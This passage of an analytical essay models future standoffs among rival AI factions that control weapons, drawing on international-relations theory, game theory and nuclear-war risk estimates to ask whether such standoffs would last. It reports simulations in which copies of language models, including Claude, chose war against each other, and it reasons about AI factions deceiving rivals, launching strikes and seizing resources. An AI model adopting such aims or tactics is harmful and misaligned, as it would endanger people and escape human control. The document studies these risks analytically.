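Copies of the same model can also end up fighting each other. In each of Chupilkin's games, all the players ran on the same model, yet most of the games ended in war. In 25 of the 52 wars in the first condition, only one of the two players attacked, so two copies with almost identical instructions made opposite choices. Payne's copies of Claude also fought after their instructions made them leaders of rival states.

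Even copies that shared a goal might disagree about how to pursue it. Suppose a faction lets each of 100 copies order a nuclear launch on its own, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so in a given crisis. The chance that at least one of them launches is about 63%. If a launch requires two copies to agree, the chance is still about 26%. The faction would have to require six to agree to bring the chance below one in a thousand.

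## Two factions or many

A standoff could have more than two sides. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that the more projects try to build AGI, the less time will pass between one success and the next. The conditions that let a second AI survive could therefore let a third or fourth survive too. Political scientists have debated since the 1960s whether additional powers make war between states more likely.

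### Waltz against Deutsch and Singer

In 1964 Kenneth Waltz, who later founded the neorealist school of international relations, argued that two great powers are safer than several. *Bipolarity and War* (Wayman) summarises his case. Each Cold War superpower had a second-strike capability that deterred the other, and was strong enough to restrain its own allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Waltz thought a government with several rivals would divide its attention and misjudge them more often. Waltz (2000) added that it is hard to estimate how strong a coalition is and whether it will hold together.

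Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, concluded the opposite, that war should become rarer and less intense as the number of powers grows. When there are only two powers, every dispute sets the same two sides against each other, but when there are more, an opponent on one issue may be an ally on another, which makes lasting hatred less likely. Deutsch and Singer also saw divided attention as a benefit. A power with four equally important rivals can give each only a quarter of its attention, which may be too little to sustain an arms race.

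Divided attention may matter less for AI factions than for governments. A government has one president and a limited number of experts, but a faction that gains a rival can run more copies of itself to watch that rival, as long as it has the computing power and the sensors. Waltz's point about coalitions applies better to AI factions, because faction A cannot learn whether C will side with B if C has not yet decided, however closely A watches C.

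The two camps also had different ideas of stability. *deutsch and singer multiple power* (2008), a reader's notes on the 1964 article, quotes a definition of stability in which no nation becomes dominant, most nations survive and no large-scale war occurs. A group of ten AI factions could lose two members in small wars and still meet this definition, while a group of two cannot lose any. But Deutsch and Singer conclude that even systems of many powers destroy themselves in the long run, and point to the Italian city-states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 in 1300 to 10 in 1527.

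Mearsheimer (1990), in *Back to the Future*, sided with Waltz. With more than two powers, two of them can gang up on a third, or a strong one can bully a weak one. The others could prevent this by combining against the aggressor, but each may leave the work to someone else, and some may wrongly believe they are not targets. Building a coalition also takes time, so an aggressor may strike before the coalition is ready. States that lose faith in the coalition may then join the aggressor, which weakens the coalition further.

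Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would become less stable after the Cold War. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023), a review of the debate, calls this forecast highly inaccurate. Russia's war in Ukraine is a serious exception to the peace, but not the struggle of all against all that he expected.

### What history can say about the number of powers

Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, counts about one war between great powers per decade over the past five centuries. They have become less frequent, with only three in the twentieth century and arguably none since 1945. This record covers hundreds of years but very few two-power systems. As the Stimson Center notes, almost every study of the question uses the Cold War as a central case, and nuclear weapons arrived at the same time. The long peace could be due to the weapons, the number of powers, or both.

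The political scientist Ted Hopf's comparison of European warfare in 1495–1521 and 1521–59 avoids the nuclear problem. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), Hopf found that wars were about equally frequent in both periods, although the number of leading powers had changed. He thought this was because the balance between attack and defence had stayed the same. If he was right, the number of AI factions may matter less than whether their hidden forces can survive an attack.

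Wayman offers a way to reconcile Waltz with Deutsch and Singer. "Bipolar" can mean that two states hold most of the power or that states have formed two hostile blocs, and either can be true without the other. In the Second World War, several great powers fought in two blocs. By the early 1970s, two superpowers still dominated Europe, but the blocs around them had loosened.

Wayman examined wars among the major powers from 1815 to 1965. When two states held most of the power, the wars that broke out tended to be smaller. When states formed two hostile blocs, war was more likely in the twentieth century, but apparently not in the nineteenth. These correlations come from a short list of wars, so they are not conclusive. Nilsson (2021), in *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited*, found some further support for the first correlation. Wars between 1816 and 1992 lasted longer on average when there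 were more powers.

Researchers also disagree about how to count powers. Three analyses variously describe the world of 1919 as dominated by one state, evenly divided among several, and unevenly divided among several. The Stimson Center concludes that systems of several powers have more wars, but that most of the extra wars are civil wars and small conflicts. It also quotes the political scientist Joseph Grieco, who sees very little reason to believe that the number of powers affects the chance of war at all. The history gives somewhat better reason to expect large, long wars among many powers than frequent ones.

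### Counting the pairs

Mearsheimer gives a simple reason to fear larger numbers: there are more pairs of rivals that could go to war. With *n* factions, the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

Suppose that each pair has a 1% chance of going to war in any year, independently of the other pairs. The table also counts the possible line-ups for a war, meaning the ways to choose two opposing sides, with any remaining factions neutral.

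| Factions | Pairs | Yearly chance of at least one war | Possible line-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3% | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.6% | 90 |
| 10 | 45 | 36% | 28,501 |

But the pairs may not be independent. If the only possible cause of war were a software flaw that all five factions shared, every pair might fail in the same year. The yearly risk of at least one war would then be 1% instead of 9.6%, although the war would involve everyone. If no two pairs ever failed in the same year, the risk would be 10%, slightly higher than if the pairs were independent. So as long as each pair's risk stays at 1%, links between pairs can greatly lower the overall risk but can hardly raise it.

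A bigger uncertainty is whether each pair's risk would stay at 1%. Extra factions might lower it, because a faction that starts a war leaves itself open to attack by the neutral ones. Five factions form ten pairs, so they would be as safe as two if the risk per pair fell to about 0.1%. But extra factions might instead raise the risk per pair by drawing each other into their quarrels. In 1914, Germany backed Austria-Hungary, its main ally, in a dispute with Serbia, and most of Europe was soon at war.

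Chupilkin's games suggest that counting pairs of rivals may overstate the danger of having more factions. War broke out in 65% of the two-player games. If each of the three pairs in a three-player game had that same independent chance of war, about 96% of those games should have ended in war, but only 81% did. Assuming instead that each player decides independently whether to attack gives 79%, which is closer to the result. By the same calculation, if two factions faced a yearly risk of 1%, five would face about 2.5%. But the models in those games behaved very differently from one another, and no player could retaliate after a surprise attack.

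A war also does not always end the standoff. If two of five factions destroy each other, the other three may still hold each other in check. The danger is greater if one of the two wins quickly and takes over everything the loser had.

### When no faction can be eliminated

Game theorists have looked for conditions under which every power survives, even if each would like to take the others' resources. In the simplest case, the side with more resources always wins a fight and suffers no losses.

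Suppose A has 40% of all resources, B has 35% and C has 25%. Any two of them can defeat the third, since A and B have 75% between them, A and C have 65%, and B and C have 60%. If the shares are instead 60%, 25% and 15%, A can defeat B and C together. An alliance of the other two can defeat A only if A has less than half of the total.

In the 40/35/25 case, C is in danger only if A and B attack it together. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, summarises a 1986 argument by Wagner that this need not happen. If A absorbed B, C could not make up the difference, so C must help B. An attacker can foresee this, so it has little reason to start. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose concluded in 1989 that three powers are more stable than two, because with only two powers nobody can correct an imbalance.

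Motin is not persuaded, because two powers that stop worrying about each other can crush the third, which has nobody else to turn to. Mearsheimer likewise treats three powers as a special case, since a state facing two attackers has no possible ally left.

Which of them is right depends on what the winners expect to do to each other. If A and B destroy C and each takes half of its 25%, A ends up with 52.5% and B with 47.5%, so A can then destroy B. B is safe only if it gets at least 15 of C's 25 percentage points, enough to bring it up to half the total. Unless B can be sure of getting that share, it is better off protecting C.

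C could also secure its safety by giving A 10%, which would make the shares 50, 35 and 15. A cannot lose to B and C together, but B and C must both stop A from gaining any more, because A could then beat the two of them combined. B won't risk attacking C either, since A might take a little of C's territory during the fighting and end up with more than half. Nobody can safely attack, so all three survive.

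This balance is fragile if the factions keep growing. A rise from 50% to 51% would give A control of everything, so B and C would have a strong motive for preventive war while A was still just below half. A secure second strike would remove much of the danger. If C can ruin any attacker even after losing its factories and data centres, it needs no ally, and A may leave it alone even if A holds 60% of the world's resources.

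Powell (1996) concluded that war is least likely when the division of benefits matches the division of power, whether or not that division is equal, so equal strength is not always safest. Suppose A and B are equally strong, and war would do each of them damage worth 20% of the prize they are dividing. Both prefer peace as long as A holds between 30% and 70% of the prize. If A holds 80%, B will attack. But if A also has an 80% chance of winning, the peaceful range is 60% to 100%, and B will accept its 20%.

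With three factions, it is harder to say which split would match their relative power. In the 40/35/25 case, each faction needs exactly one partner to win. C is as useful an ally as A, so it might demand a third of everything despite holding only a quarter of the resources. A may think it deserves 40%. Both claims are reasonable, so the factions could fight over which split to use.

### Three powers in the ancient world

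Motin tested these ideas on three ancient systems: the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD, and China again in the sixth century. Motin concludes that systems with three powers are more warlike than those with two, or with four or more, that the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest, and that if one power collapses, the other two race to seize what it had.

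In an example where three powers hold shares of 9, 6 and 3, the weakest does slightly better by opposing the leader. If it helps the leader defeat the middle power, it might end up with 5 and the leader with 13. If it helps the middle power defeat the leader, it might end up with 6 and the middle power with 12. However, it would prefer that both rivals survive.

Three cases are a small sample, and other scholars count the powers differently. Motin, for instance, leaves out the years around the Second World War, which another scholar treats as a contest between three powers. Ancient kingdoms also couldn't devastate their conquerors after losing a war. The finding that one power's collapse tempts its neighbours may be the one that applies best to AI factions. If a software failure disabled most of one faction's defences for a day, each rival would have a reason to act before the other did.

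### Suspicion, provocation and waiting

If A and B are the only AI factions and A's power grid fails, A can suspect only B or an accident. A third faction adds another suspect, which makes punishment less reliable.

Suppose a secret attack gains the attacker 10. If A always identifies the culprit, it can deter the attack by threatening a loss of more than 10. If A punishes the right faction only 60% of the time, the threatened loss must exceed about 17. With five factions and no evidence, A might pick one of four suspects at random, and the threatened loss would have to exceed 40. A would also punish an innocent faction three times out of four, making a new enemy.

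But an innocent suspect can help identify the attacker, because it has good reason to open its records and share what it knows. A standoff between two factions has no such witness. The witness may be lying, however, and the attacker has the same reason to appear cooperative.

A third faction could gain a great deal by tricking its two rivals into fighting. Suppose again that the shares are 40, 35 and 25, and that a war between A and B destroys half of what each has. If neither wins, A is left with 20 and B with 17.5, while C still has its original 25 and has gone from weakest to strongest.

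Waiting on the sidelines for this is risky. If A wins and takes whatever is left, it has 37.5 and C has lost its only possible ally. If the war destroys only a fifth of what A and B had, the winner has 60 against C's 25. C ends up stronger than the winner only if the war destroys more than two-thirds of A and B's combined resources. Mearsheimer warns that the strategy fails when one side conquers the other quickly, which could easily happen in a war between AIs.

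C's chance to profit also gives A and B a reason not to fight, since both can foresee it. Before attacking B, A must expect to win with enough left to deal with C. A bystander with a secure arsenal could therefore make the other two more peaceful, even if it wished them harm.

A bystander that prefers peace can also help rivals settle their disputes. Wayman describes how neutral states offer meeting places, propose terms that neither side would accept from its enemy, or decide a dispute themselves. In 1968, the United States and North Vietnam accepted France's offer to host their talks in Paris. A third AI faction could inspect two rivals that would not let each other in, or act as the trusted third party that Dai thought would be missing if only two groups remained.

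### Deterring two rivals at once

A faction with two rivals may need far more than twice the weapons it would need with one. Suppose all factions have equal arsenals, a surprise attack by one destroys 30% of its victim's weapons, and a faction needs 100 surviving weapons to ruin one rival. If it has only one rival, 143 weapons are enough, because 70% of them survive. If it has two rivals and both attack together, only 40% survive, and the faction needs 200 survivors to ruin them both, so it has to start with 500.

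Suppose three factions have equal arsenals and each can destroy half of another's. Two of them attacking together could destroy all of the third's weapons, and the third would gain nothing by building more if its rivals did the same. This problem arises when attackers can find the weapons. If they cannot locate a faction's submarines, a second attacker makes little difference, and 200 weapons at sea would be enough to deter both.

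Arms control has the same difficulty. Two rivals can agree on equal forces, but three cannot each have as many weapons as the other two combined. If each accepts a limit of 1,000 weapons, any two have 2,000 between them. A faction that fears an alliance against it will want a higher limit for itself, and the others will see the extra weapons as a threat.

A faction also has to keep some weapons in reserve, because using them all to retaliate against B would leave it defenceless against C. B might therefore expect only a limited response. But C's presence also gives the victim a reason to retaliate, since letting one attack go unpunished encourages another. The victim would need enough weapons to punish B and still deter C.

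The United States, Russia and China may already face a version of this problem. Motin counts all three as great powers with nuclear forces that could survive an attack, and says China lacked such forces during the Cold War. The Stimson Center instead sees power spreading to many middle-sized states, and so finds no example yet of a nuclear age with several great powers. Waltz himself thought in 1993 that nuclear weapons would restore much of the simplicity of a two-power world, presumably because each power could deter the others without allies.

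Theorists who agree that states balance against threats still disagree about who should side with whom. Motin expects the two weaker powers to join against the strongest, and criticises pundits who expect Russia to side with the United States against China. According to an article in India's World, Mearsheimer calls the partnership between Moscow and Beijing an anomaly, because Russia and the United States would otherwise have strong reasons to balance China together. He partly blames Western efforts to bring Ukraine into NATO. If experts cannot agree which state most threatens Russia, a rule that factions balance against the greatest threat may not predict much about AI either.

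### Whether many factions would form two blocs

One argument for a lasting balance comes from strategy games such as *Civilization*. In these games, more land brings more cities, research and soldiers, so an early leader should be able to overwhelm everyone else. But experienced players often see this coming and combine against the leader. The survivors may eventually form two large, almost equally strong alliances. AI factions might also combine in this way, so that the strongest could defeat any one of its rivals but not all of them together. This would require the strongest faction to grow slowly enough for the others to react.

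Like these players, AIs could communicate instantly, understand how a small lead grows, and avoid many of the rebellions and divided loyalties that hampered historical empires. The comparison is therefore more useful for AIs than for most states.

But the two alliances in such games often keep fighting each other until the game ends, so they prevent conquest without producing an armed peace. The players also want to win, and only one side can, while an AI faction might be satisfied with enough energy and materials for its own projects. A satisfied faction has less reason to attack, but also less reason to commit resources to an alliance against another.

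The games may also make balance look easier than it is. Large empires tend to become unbeatable, so designers add penalties such as rising maintenance costs and unhappy citizens. Real empires did not necessarily suffer from these, and an AI made of loyal copies might suffer even less. Nobody seems to have collected records of such games to measure how often two equal blocs form, so the argument relies on players' experience.

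If many AI factions did form two hostile blocs, Wayman's evidence would be a reason to worry. He associates several independent powers with larger wars, and two hostile blocs with more frequent wars in the twentieth century, and this arrangement would have both features. The blocs might prevent one leader from conquering everyone but also make a general war more likely.

Five factions with 30, 20, 20, 15 and 15 percent of total power could form two equal blocs, with the 30 and one 20 on one side and the other three factions on the other. If a faction with 15 percent changed sides, the balance would become 65 to 35. Losing even its smallest member would leave either bloc much weaker than its rival, so that member could drag its allies into its quarrels, much as Austria-Hungary did with Germany. The same dependence would give bargaining power to any small party that could tip the balance, possibly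 including humans. If each faction had its own secure second strike, the blocs would have less need to rescue a reckless ally.

### Whether AIs would change sides faster than states

Governments often change alliances slowly because they have to persuade voters, overcome old hostilities and negotiate treaties. Two AI factions might agree on an alliance within seconds. This speed could solve one of the problems Mearsheimer raises, because an aggressor would have less time to strike before a coalition formed against it. It could equally help two factions agree to attack a third before the victim noticed.

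Fast bargaining may also never reach a settlement. Suppose any two of three factions can decide how to divide 90 units. A and B agree to take 45 each. C offers B 50 and keeps 40 for itself. A, which now gets nothing, offers C 45 and keeps 45. Whatever two factions agree on, the third can offer one of them more. States may stay with one partner simply because switching is slow or looks dishonourable. Without these obstacles, every alliance might be temporary, and a faction that expected its partner to leave might attack first.

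AIs that could read each other's code might form more reliable alliances by binding themselves to defend each other. But these alliances would be more rigid, since members could not drop a reckless ally or switch sides to oppose whoever became too strong.

Practical ties could also slow changes of alliance. Allies that share sensors or computing power learn each other's weaknesses, so leaving an alliance means facing a former partner that knows where to attack. A faction could aim long-range missiles at a new enemy almost at once, but it might need weeks to move factories or build defences on a different border.

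AI factions would probably make new agreements much faster than states, but their ability to act on those agreements would vary a great deal. An ally that takes a second to promise help is of little use if its forces take a day to arrive and the victim loses all its weapons in an hour. The promise is much more useful to a victim that can survive the first attack.

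## How long a standoff could last

A small yearly risk of war adds up to a large risk if a standoff lasts for centuries, however many factions take part. Nobody knows the yearly risk for AI factions. Researchers' estimates of the yearly risk under nuclear deterrence differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

### How small risks add up

Let *p* be the yearly hazard rate, or risk of failure. If *p* never changes, the standoff survives *n* years with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that it fails at some point in those years is

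1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | Fails within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a standoff has a 1% chance of ending each year, it lasts 100 years on average. Half of all such standoffs would end within 69 years, but a few very long ones pull the average up. If the yearly risk were ten times smaller, the average duration would be ten times longer.

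*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) uses a closely related formula for events that can happen at any moment. If they happen at a constant rate of *λ* a year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*λt*). Unlike a probability, a rate can be greater than 1. Something that happens five times a year on average has a 99.3% chance of happening at least once in a given year. For rare events such as wars, the yearly rate and the yearly probability are almost equal.

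### Estimates for nuclear deterrence

Baum and colleagues reject estimating the yearly risk of nuclear war by counting one war in 72 years, which would give about 1.4%. That war took place when only the United States had nuclear weapons, in 1945, so nobody could deter it by threatening to retaliate in kind. The count also ignores later incidents that might have ended in nuclear war.

Another method is to divide the path to war into steps, some of which have already happened. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, did this in 2008 for a crisis like the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. In the version that Baum and colleagues set out, the yearly rate of all-out war is

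The rate of all-out war is the rate of initiating events multiplied by the chance that such an event leads to a major crisis, the chance that someone then uses a nuclear weapon, and the chance that this leads to all-out war.

Hellman took the first two numbers from history. There had been three possible initiating events, which gave a rate of 0.06 a year, and the chance that one would become a major crisis was about a third. No historical figures exist for the last two steps, so Hellman tried values from 10% to 50% for each. The lowest values give 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.02% a year, and the highest give about 0.5%. Hellman calls even this range a lower bound, because it covers only one way for deterrence to fail. Baum and colleagues object that the historical numbers needed ranges too, because three events is a very small sample and with slightly different luck there might have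 been one or five.

Hellman later preferred a simpler method, described in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), of looking for figures that are clearly too high or too low. A risk of 10% a year is almost surely too high, since the world would then have had less than a 1 in 500 chance of getting through 60 years without a nuclear war. A risk of 0.1% seems too low, because it implies that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a nuclear war. That leaves roughly 1% a year, or between 0.3% and 3%. The upper limit is based on evidence, but the lower one is based on a feeling that deterrence could not last a thousand years, which is the point in dispute.

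Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, used Bayes' rule to estimate the risk of nuclear war over the first 66 years of the nuclear age. President Kennedy had put the odds of war in the Cuban crisis between one in three and even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy had put them at one in a hundred. Lundgren started from the midpoint, about 21%, and lowered it to 11.5% because neither side launched an invasion or anything similar. Lundgren assumed that the other Cold War crises were together as dangerous as Cuba. They also ended without nuclear war, which lowered the estimate for Cuba to 7.5% and made the combined estimate for all the crises about 14%.

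Accidents and false alarms added a 35% risk of nuclear war during the Cold War. Combining this with the risk from crises gives a 44% chance, counting only the crises and alarms that actually happened. Lundgren's main estimate, 61%, also allows for a conventional war turning nuclear and for crises coming at worse times. For example, both superpowers were under pressure to launch on warning by the late 1970s, and Lundgren calculates that a crisis like the one over Cuba would then have carried a 37% risk of nuclear war instead of 14%. Spread over the 44 years of the Cold War, the 61% comes to about 2.1% a year.

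These results depend heavily on judgement. Lundgren counts Petrov's 1983 false alarm as a real mistake by the Soviet command system, because its procedures called for him to pass the warning on. Without that incident, the risk from accidents falls from 35% to 15%. Someone who thinks Petrov's doubts were part of how the system worked would prefer the lower figure. When Lundgren halved or doubled each of ten model inputs in the more hopeful direction, the 61% estimate fell to 16%. Changing them in the less hopeful direction raised it to 95%.

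Rethink Priorities (2019), a research group, combined historical evidence, expert surveys and forecasts by people with a good record of predicting world events. It estimated the yearly chance of any nuclear war at about 1.1% and of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38%, but warned that these figures are "deceptively precise". For the US-Russian case, one survey of security experts implied 0.24% a year, while the forecasters' answers implied only 0.01%, though they were asked only about the period up to 2021. The group also used Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of 0.9% a year for accidental war alone. An accidental war cannot be more likely than a war from any cause, so at least one of these sources must be badly wrong, unless the risk changed a great deal between estimates.

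The table shows what the yearly figures would mean if they stayed constant for a century.

| Estimate | Type of war | Yearly risk | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | All-out war through a crisis like Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% | 2% to 39% |
| Hellman, 2020 | All-out nuclear war | 0.3% to 3% | 26% to 95% |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war during the Cold War | 2.1% | 88% |
| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1% | 67% |
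| Rethink Priorities | US-Russian nuclear war | 0.38% | 32% |

A constant yearly risk is a simplification. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, suggests that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence, although it was only 0.13% of that time. Hellman still uses a constant rate for the future because nobody can predict when the next such month will come.

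It may be more natural to count the risk per crisis. Hellman (2022) puts the chance of all-out nuclear war in a crisis like the one in 1962 at more than 10%. At exactly 10%, one such crisis every 50 years adds about 0.2% a year to the risk, and one every five years adds about 2%. One pair of AI factions could therefore have a much shorter standoff than another pair with equally good weapons and safeguards, just because it had crises more often.

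### Whether such numbers mean anything

Some experts think the risk of nuclear war is close to zero. Mueller's *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* quotes Waltz and Robert Art, who called the probability of war between America and Russia "practically nil" because both sides feared escalation.

Others doubt that anyone can estimate the risk. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* argues that nuclear use is too rare for past frequencies to be a guide, and that nobody can say which of two personal estimates is better. Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates differed by a factor of more than 30 in a crisis they were both managing. The economist Alain Enthoven once told an Air Force general, "I've fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Observers may also overestimate the danger because governments make threats in public but often work to ease tensions in private.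 Brookings recommends studying how a war could start and making each path to war less attractive, without trying to calculate the overall risk.

Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, measured how much experts disagree about such risks. In three workshops, 36 specialists and skilled forecasters considered hypothetical crises in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance that each crisis would escalate through a series of steps, ending with a nuclear attack on a US state. For one crisis with China, their estimates of the chance of reaching the last step differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once every second, one participant's figures implied an all-out nuclear war after about 11 seconds, while another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

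Multiplying the probabilities of several steps magnifies such disagreements. If one person puts the chance of each of five steps at 10% and another puts it at 1%, their overall estimates are one in 100,000 and one in 10 billion, so a tenfold difference at each step becomes a 100,000-fold difference overall. Kwong and colleagues nevertheless found broad agreement across the three workshops on which steps it would be most useful to make less likely.

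Very rough estimates can still be useful. Hellman compares a yearly nuclear war risk of one in 100 million, about the same as the risk of an asteroid impact that would wipe out humanity, with one of 1%. At 1%, a child born today would more likely than not see a nuclear war in their lifetime. Even an estimate wrong by a factor of ten could be enough to distinguish these risks. Andrew Bennett, writing about historical case studies, thinks a fuller list of close calls could help set a lower bound on the risk, but could not give a precise figure. Scouras, in *Reflections*, concludes that no single method is sufficient and recommends combining them.

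None of the percentages applies to AI factions, whose weapons, fears and ways of making decisions could be very different from those of governments. The estimated yearly risks range from 0.01% to 3%, which correspond to average durations of 10,000 years and 33 years. There is much less evidence about AI factions than about nuclear powers, so estimates for AI factions deserve even less confidence.

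### Whether failure is inevitable

A standoff that carries the same risk of failure every year will eventually fail. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall (2022) argues that under nuclear deterrence, catastrophe is inevitable in the long run if nothing is done. In 1960, the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow went further and called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty".

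The political scientist Joseph Nye disputes this reasoning in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). He argues that people learn from what happens, so the risk in one period depends on earlier periods, unlike in a series of coin flips. He thinks the risk was lower in 1963 because it had been so high in 1962. Even a small accidental war might frighten governments into being more careful afterwards.

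Nye illustrates the coin-flip argument with a 1% risk of war every 40 years, which he says becomes 99% after 8,000 years. 8,000 years is 200 such periods, so the correct figure is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Reaching 99% would take about 18,000 years, but this error does not affect his objection.

Nye is right that the years are not independent, but that alone does not make a standoff likely to last. Suppose the risk alternates between zero in calm years and 2% in tense ones. The chance of failure over a century is 64%, almost the same as with a steady 1%. A standoff has a chance of lasting forever only if its yearly risks, added up over endless years, have a finite total. The total is infinite if the risk keeps returning to 1%, even if it falls in between.

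*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) shows that if the risk of war falls by the same proportion every year, the chance that war ever happens stays below 100%, whatever the starting risk. Nye cites an example from Richard Garwin in which the risk is 1% this year and falls by a fifth each year. The chance that war ever happens is then only about 5%.

When the starting risk *p* and the yearly reduction *r* are both small, the chance that the standoff lasts forever is roughly e^(−*p*/*r*). The table assumes a starting risk of 1%.

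| Yearly reduction in the risk | Chance of surviving a century | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 38% | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 45% | 13% |
| 2% | 65% | 61% |
| 20% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% |

If the annual risk falls by 2% a year, about nine-tenths of the total risk comes in the first century. If AI factions could steadily improve their safeguards, the early years would matter much more than the distant future.

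However, war can still be certain eventually even if the yearly risk keeps falling. Avenhaus and colleagues found that this happens if the reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and falls by 10% in the first year, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third and so on, it never goes below about 0.8%. War can also be certain eventually if the risk falls towards zero too slowly. Suppose it is 1% now, 0.5% after 100 years, about 0.33% after 200 and 0.25% after 300. A standoff that follows this pattern has about a 50% chance of lasting 100 years, 10% of lasting 900 years and 1% of lasting 9,900.

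AI factions might reduce some risks quickly by fixing each fault after it caused a false alarm and passing the lesson on to every later version of themselves. New technology is a greater obstacle, because experience with old weapons may not help with new ones. If a breakthrough came once a century and each had a 1% chance of ending the standoff, the chance of failure over 10,000 years would be 63%, even if the factions had eliminated every other risk. Breakthroughs might eventually run out if there is a limit to what technology can do. Until then, the factions could steadily lower the risk only if they kept solving problems they had never seen before.

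### What a long peace can teach

A long peace is evidence that the yearly risk is low, though it can take centuries for that evidence to become strong. Suppose an observer thinks that a standoff is equally likely to have a yearly risk of 1% or 0.01%. It would survive a century with probability 36.6% in the first case and 99.0% in the second. If it does survive, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the risk is 0.01% from 50% to

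0.990 / (0.990 + 0.366) = 73%.

After ten quiet years, the figure would be 52%, so the observer would have learned almost nothing. After 500 years, it would be over 99%. Telling a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.01% takes much longer. A quiet century would raise the probability that the risk is the lower one only from 50% to 52%.

Uncertainty about the risk also makes very long standoffs more likely than they would be if the risk were known to equal its average. In the example, the annual risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, which averages about 0.5%. A standoff with a known annual risk of 0.5% would have a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000 years. With the uncertain risk, the chance is about 45%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the risk is 0.01%.

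For the same reason, old standoffs can look as if they have become safer when they have not. Suppose there are 1,000 standoffs with a 1% yearly risk of failure and 1,000 with a 0.01% risk. In the first year, about 0.5% of them fail. After a century, about 366 of the riskier ones and 990 of the others are left, and only about 0.3% of these fail in the next year. The rate falls because most of the riskier standoffs have already failed, though the risk to each remaining one has not changed. Much the same thing happened in Chupilkin's games, where the more aggressive players dropped out early by going to war.

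The calculation also assumes that the next century will resemble the last. Kugler and Zagare (1990), in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, suggest that the superpowers may have avoided war because the conditions for one had not yet arisen. Before 1914, people could likewise have credited alliances and the balance of power with keeping the peace. In their theory, the dangerous time is when a rising power catches up with the leading one. About half of such transitions between major powers led to a major war. If AI factions faced the same odds, a thousand years without a transition would be weak evidence that they would survive one.

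Close calls can provide information that a count of peaceful years leaves out. Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss that has always landed on the side of peace, though in 1962 the coin teetered on its edge first. Similarly, the Concorde airliner had no fatal accidents before July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and the leaking fuel caught fire. Its tyres had long been failing at between ten and a hundred times the rate for ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of those failures had punctured a tank. Anyone who studied those failures could have seen the danger before the crash. AI factions could study their own close calls in the same way, but each would have reason to hide them from its rivals.

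People can also underestimate the risk of nuclear war because they have survived. Baum and colleagues note that a large enough nuclear war would have left far fewer people, or none, to look back on it. People who look back on decades without such a war therefore see an encouraging record, even if they were very lucky. Baum and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably higher than the historical record suggests.

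The size of this correction depends on who would survive to observe a failure. If war would kill every possible observer, someone could argue that a century without war is no evidence about the risk, because nobody could have observed anything else. On that view, the 73% should go back to 50%. The opposing argument is that survival was more likely if the risk was low, so being alive is still some evidence that the risk was low. The problem is smaller for an AI faction that expects to keep some copies running after a war, since it could have observed a failure and did not.

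### Standoffs between fast minds

An AI faction might think a thousand times as fast as a person and so experience a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. The yearly risks in the tables could refer to either kind of year.

Suppose the danger comes from the factions' own decisions, such as threats and changes in military plans, and they make these decisions a thousand times as often as human governments would, fitting a thousand subjective years into each calendar year. If the risk of failure is 0.1% per subjective year, the chance of failure in one calendar year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A standoff that seemed very stable to the factions might therefore end within a calendar year. To bring the risk down to 0.1% per calendar year, each decision would have to be about a thousand times safer.

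If the danger comes from physical events, such as solar storms or worn-out parts, faster thinking does not raise the risk per calendar year. At a risk of 0.1% per calendar year, the standoff would still last 1,000 calendar years on average, which would feel like a million years to the factions. Faster thinking could even help, because 20 minutes spent checking an alarm would give a faction about two weeks of thinking time. This advantage disappears if its rival's weapons are also a thousand times as fast.

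Baum and colleagues' model can combine these cases. It multiplies the rate of each kind of dangerous event by the chance that one such event leads to war, then adds the results. Suppose there are ten alarms a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a war. The total risk is about 0.1% a year. If faster thinking makes each alarm ten times less likely to cause a war, the risk falls to 0.01%. But if most alarms are reactions to the other side's moves, and those moves become a thousand times as frequent, there will be about 10,000 alarms a year. Even with the lower risk per alarm, the total risk rises to about 10% a year.

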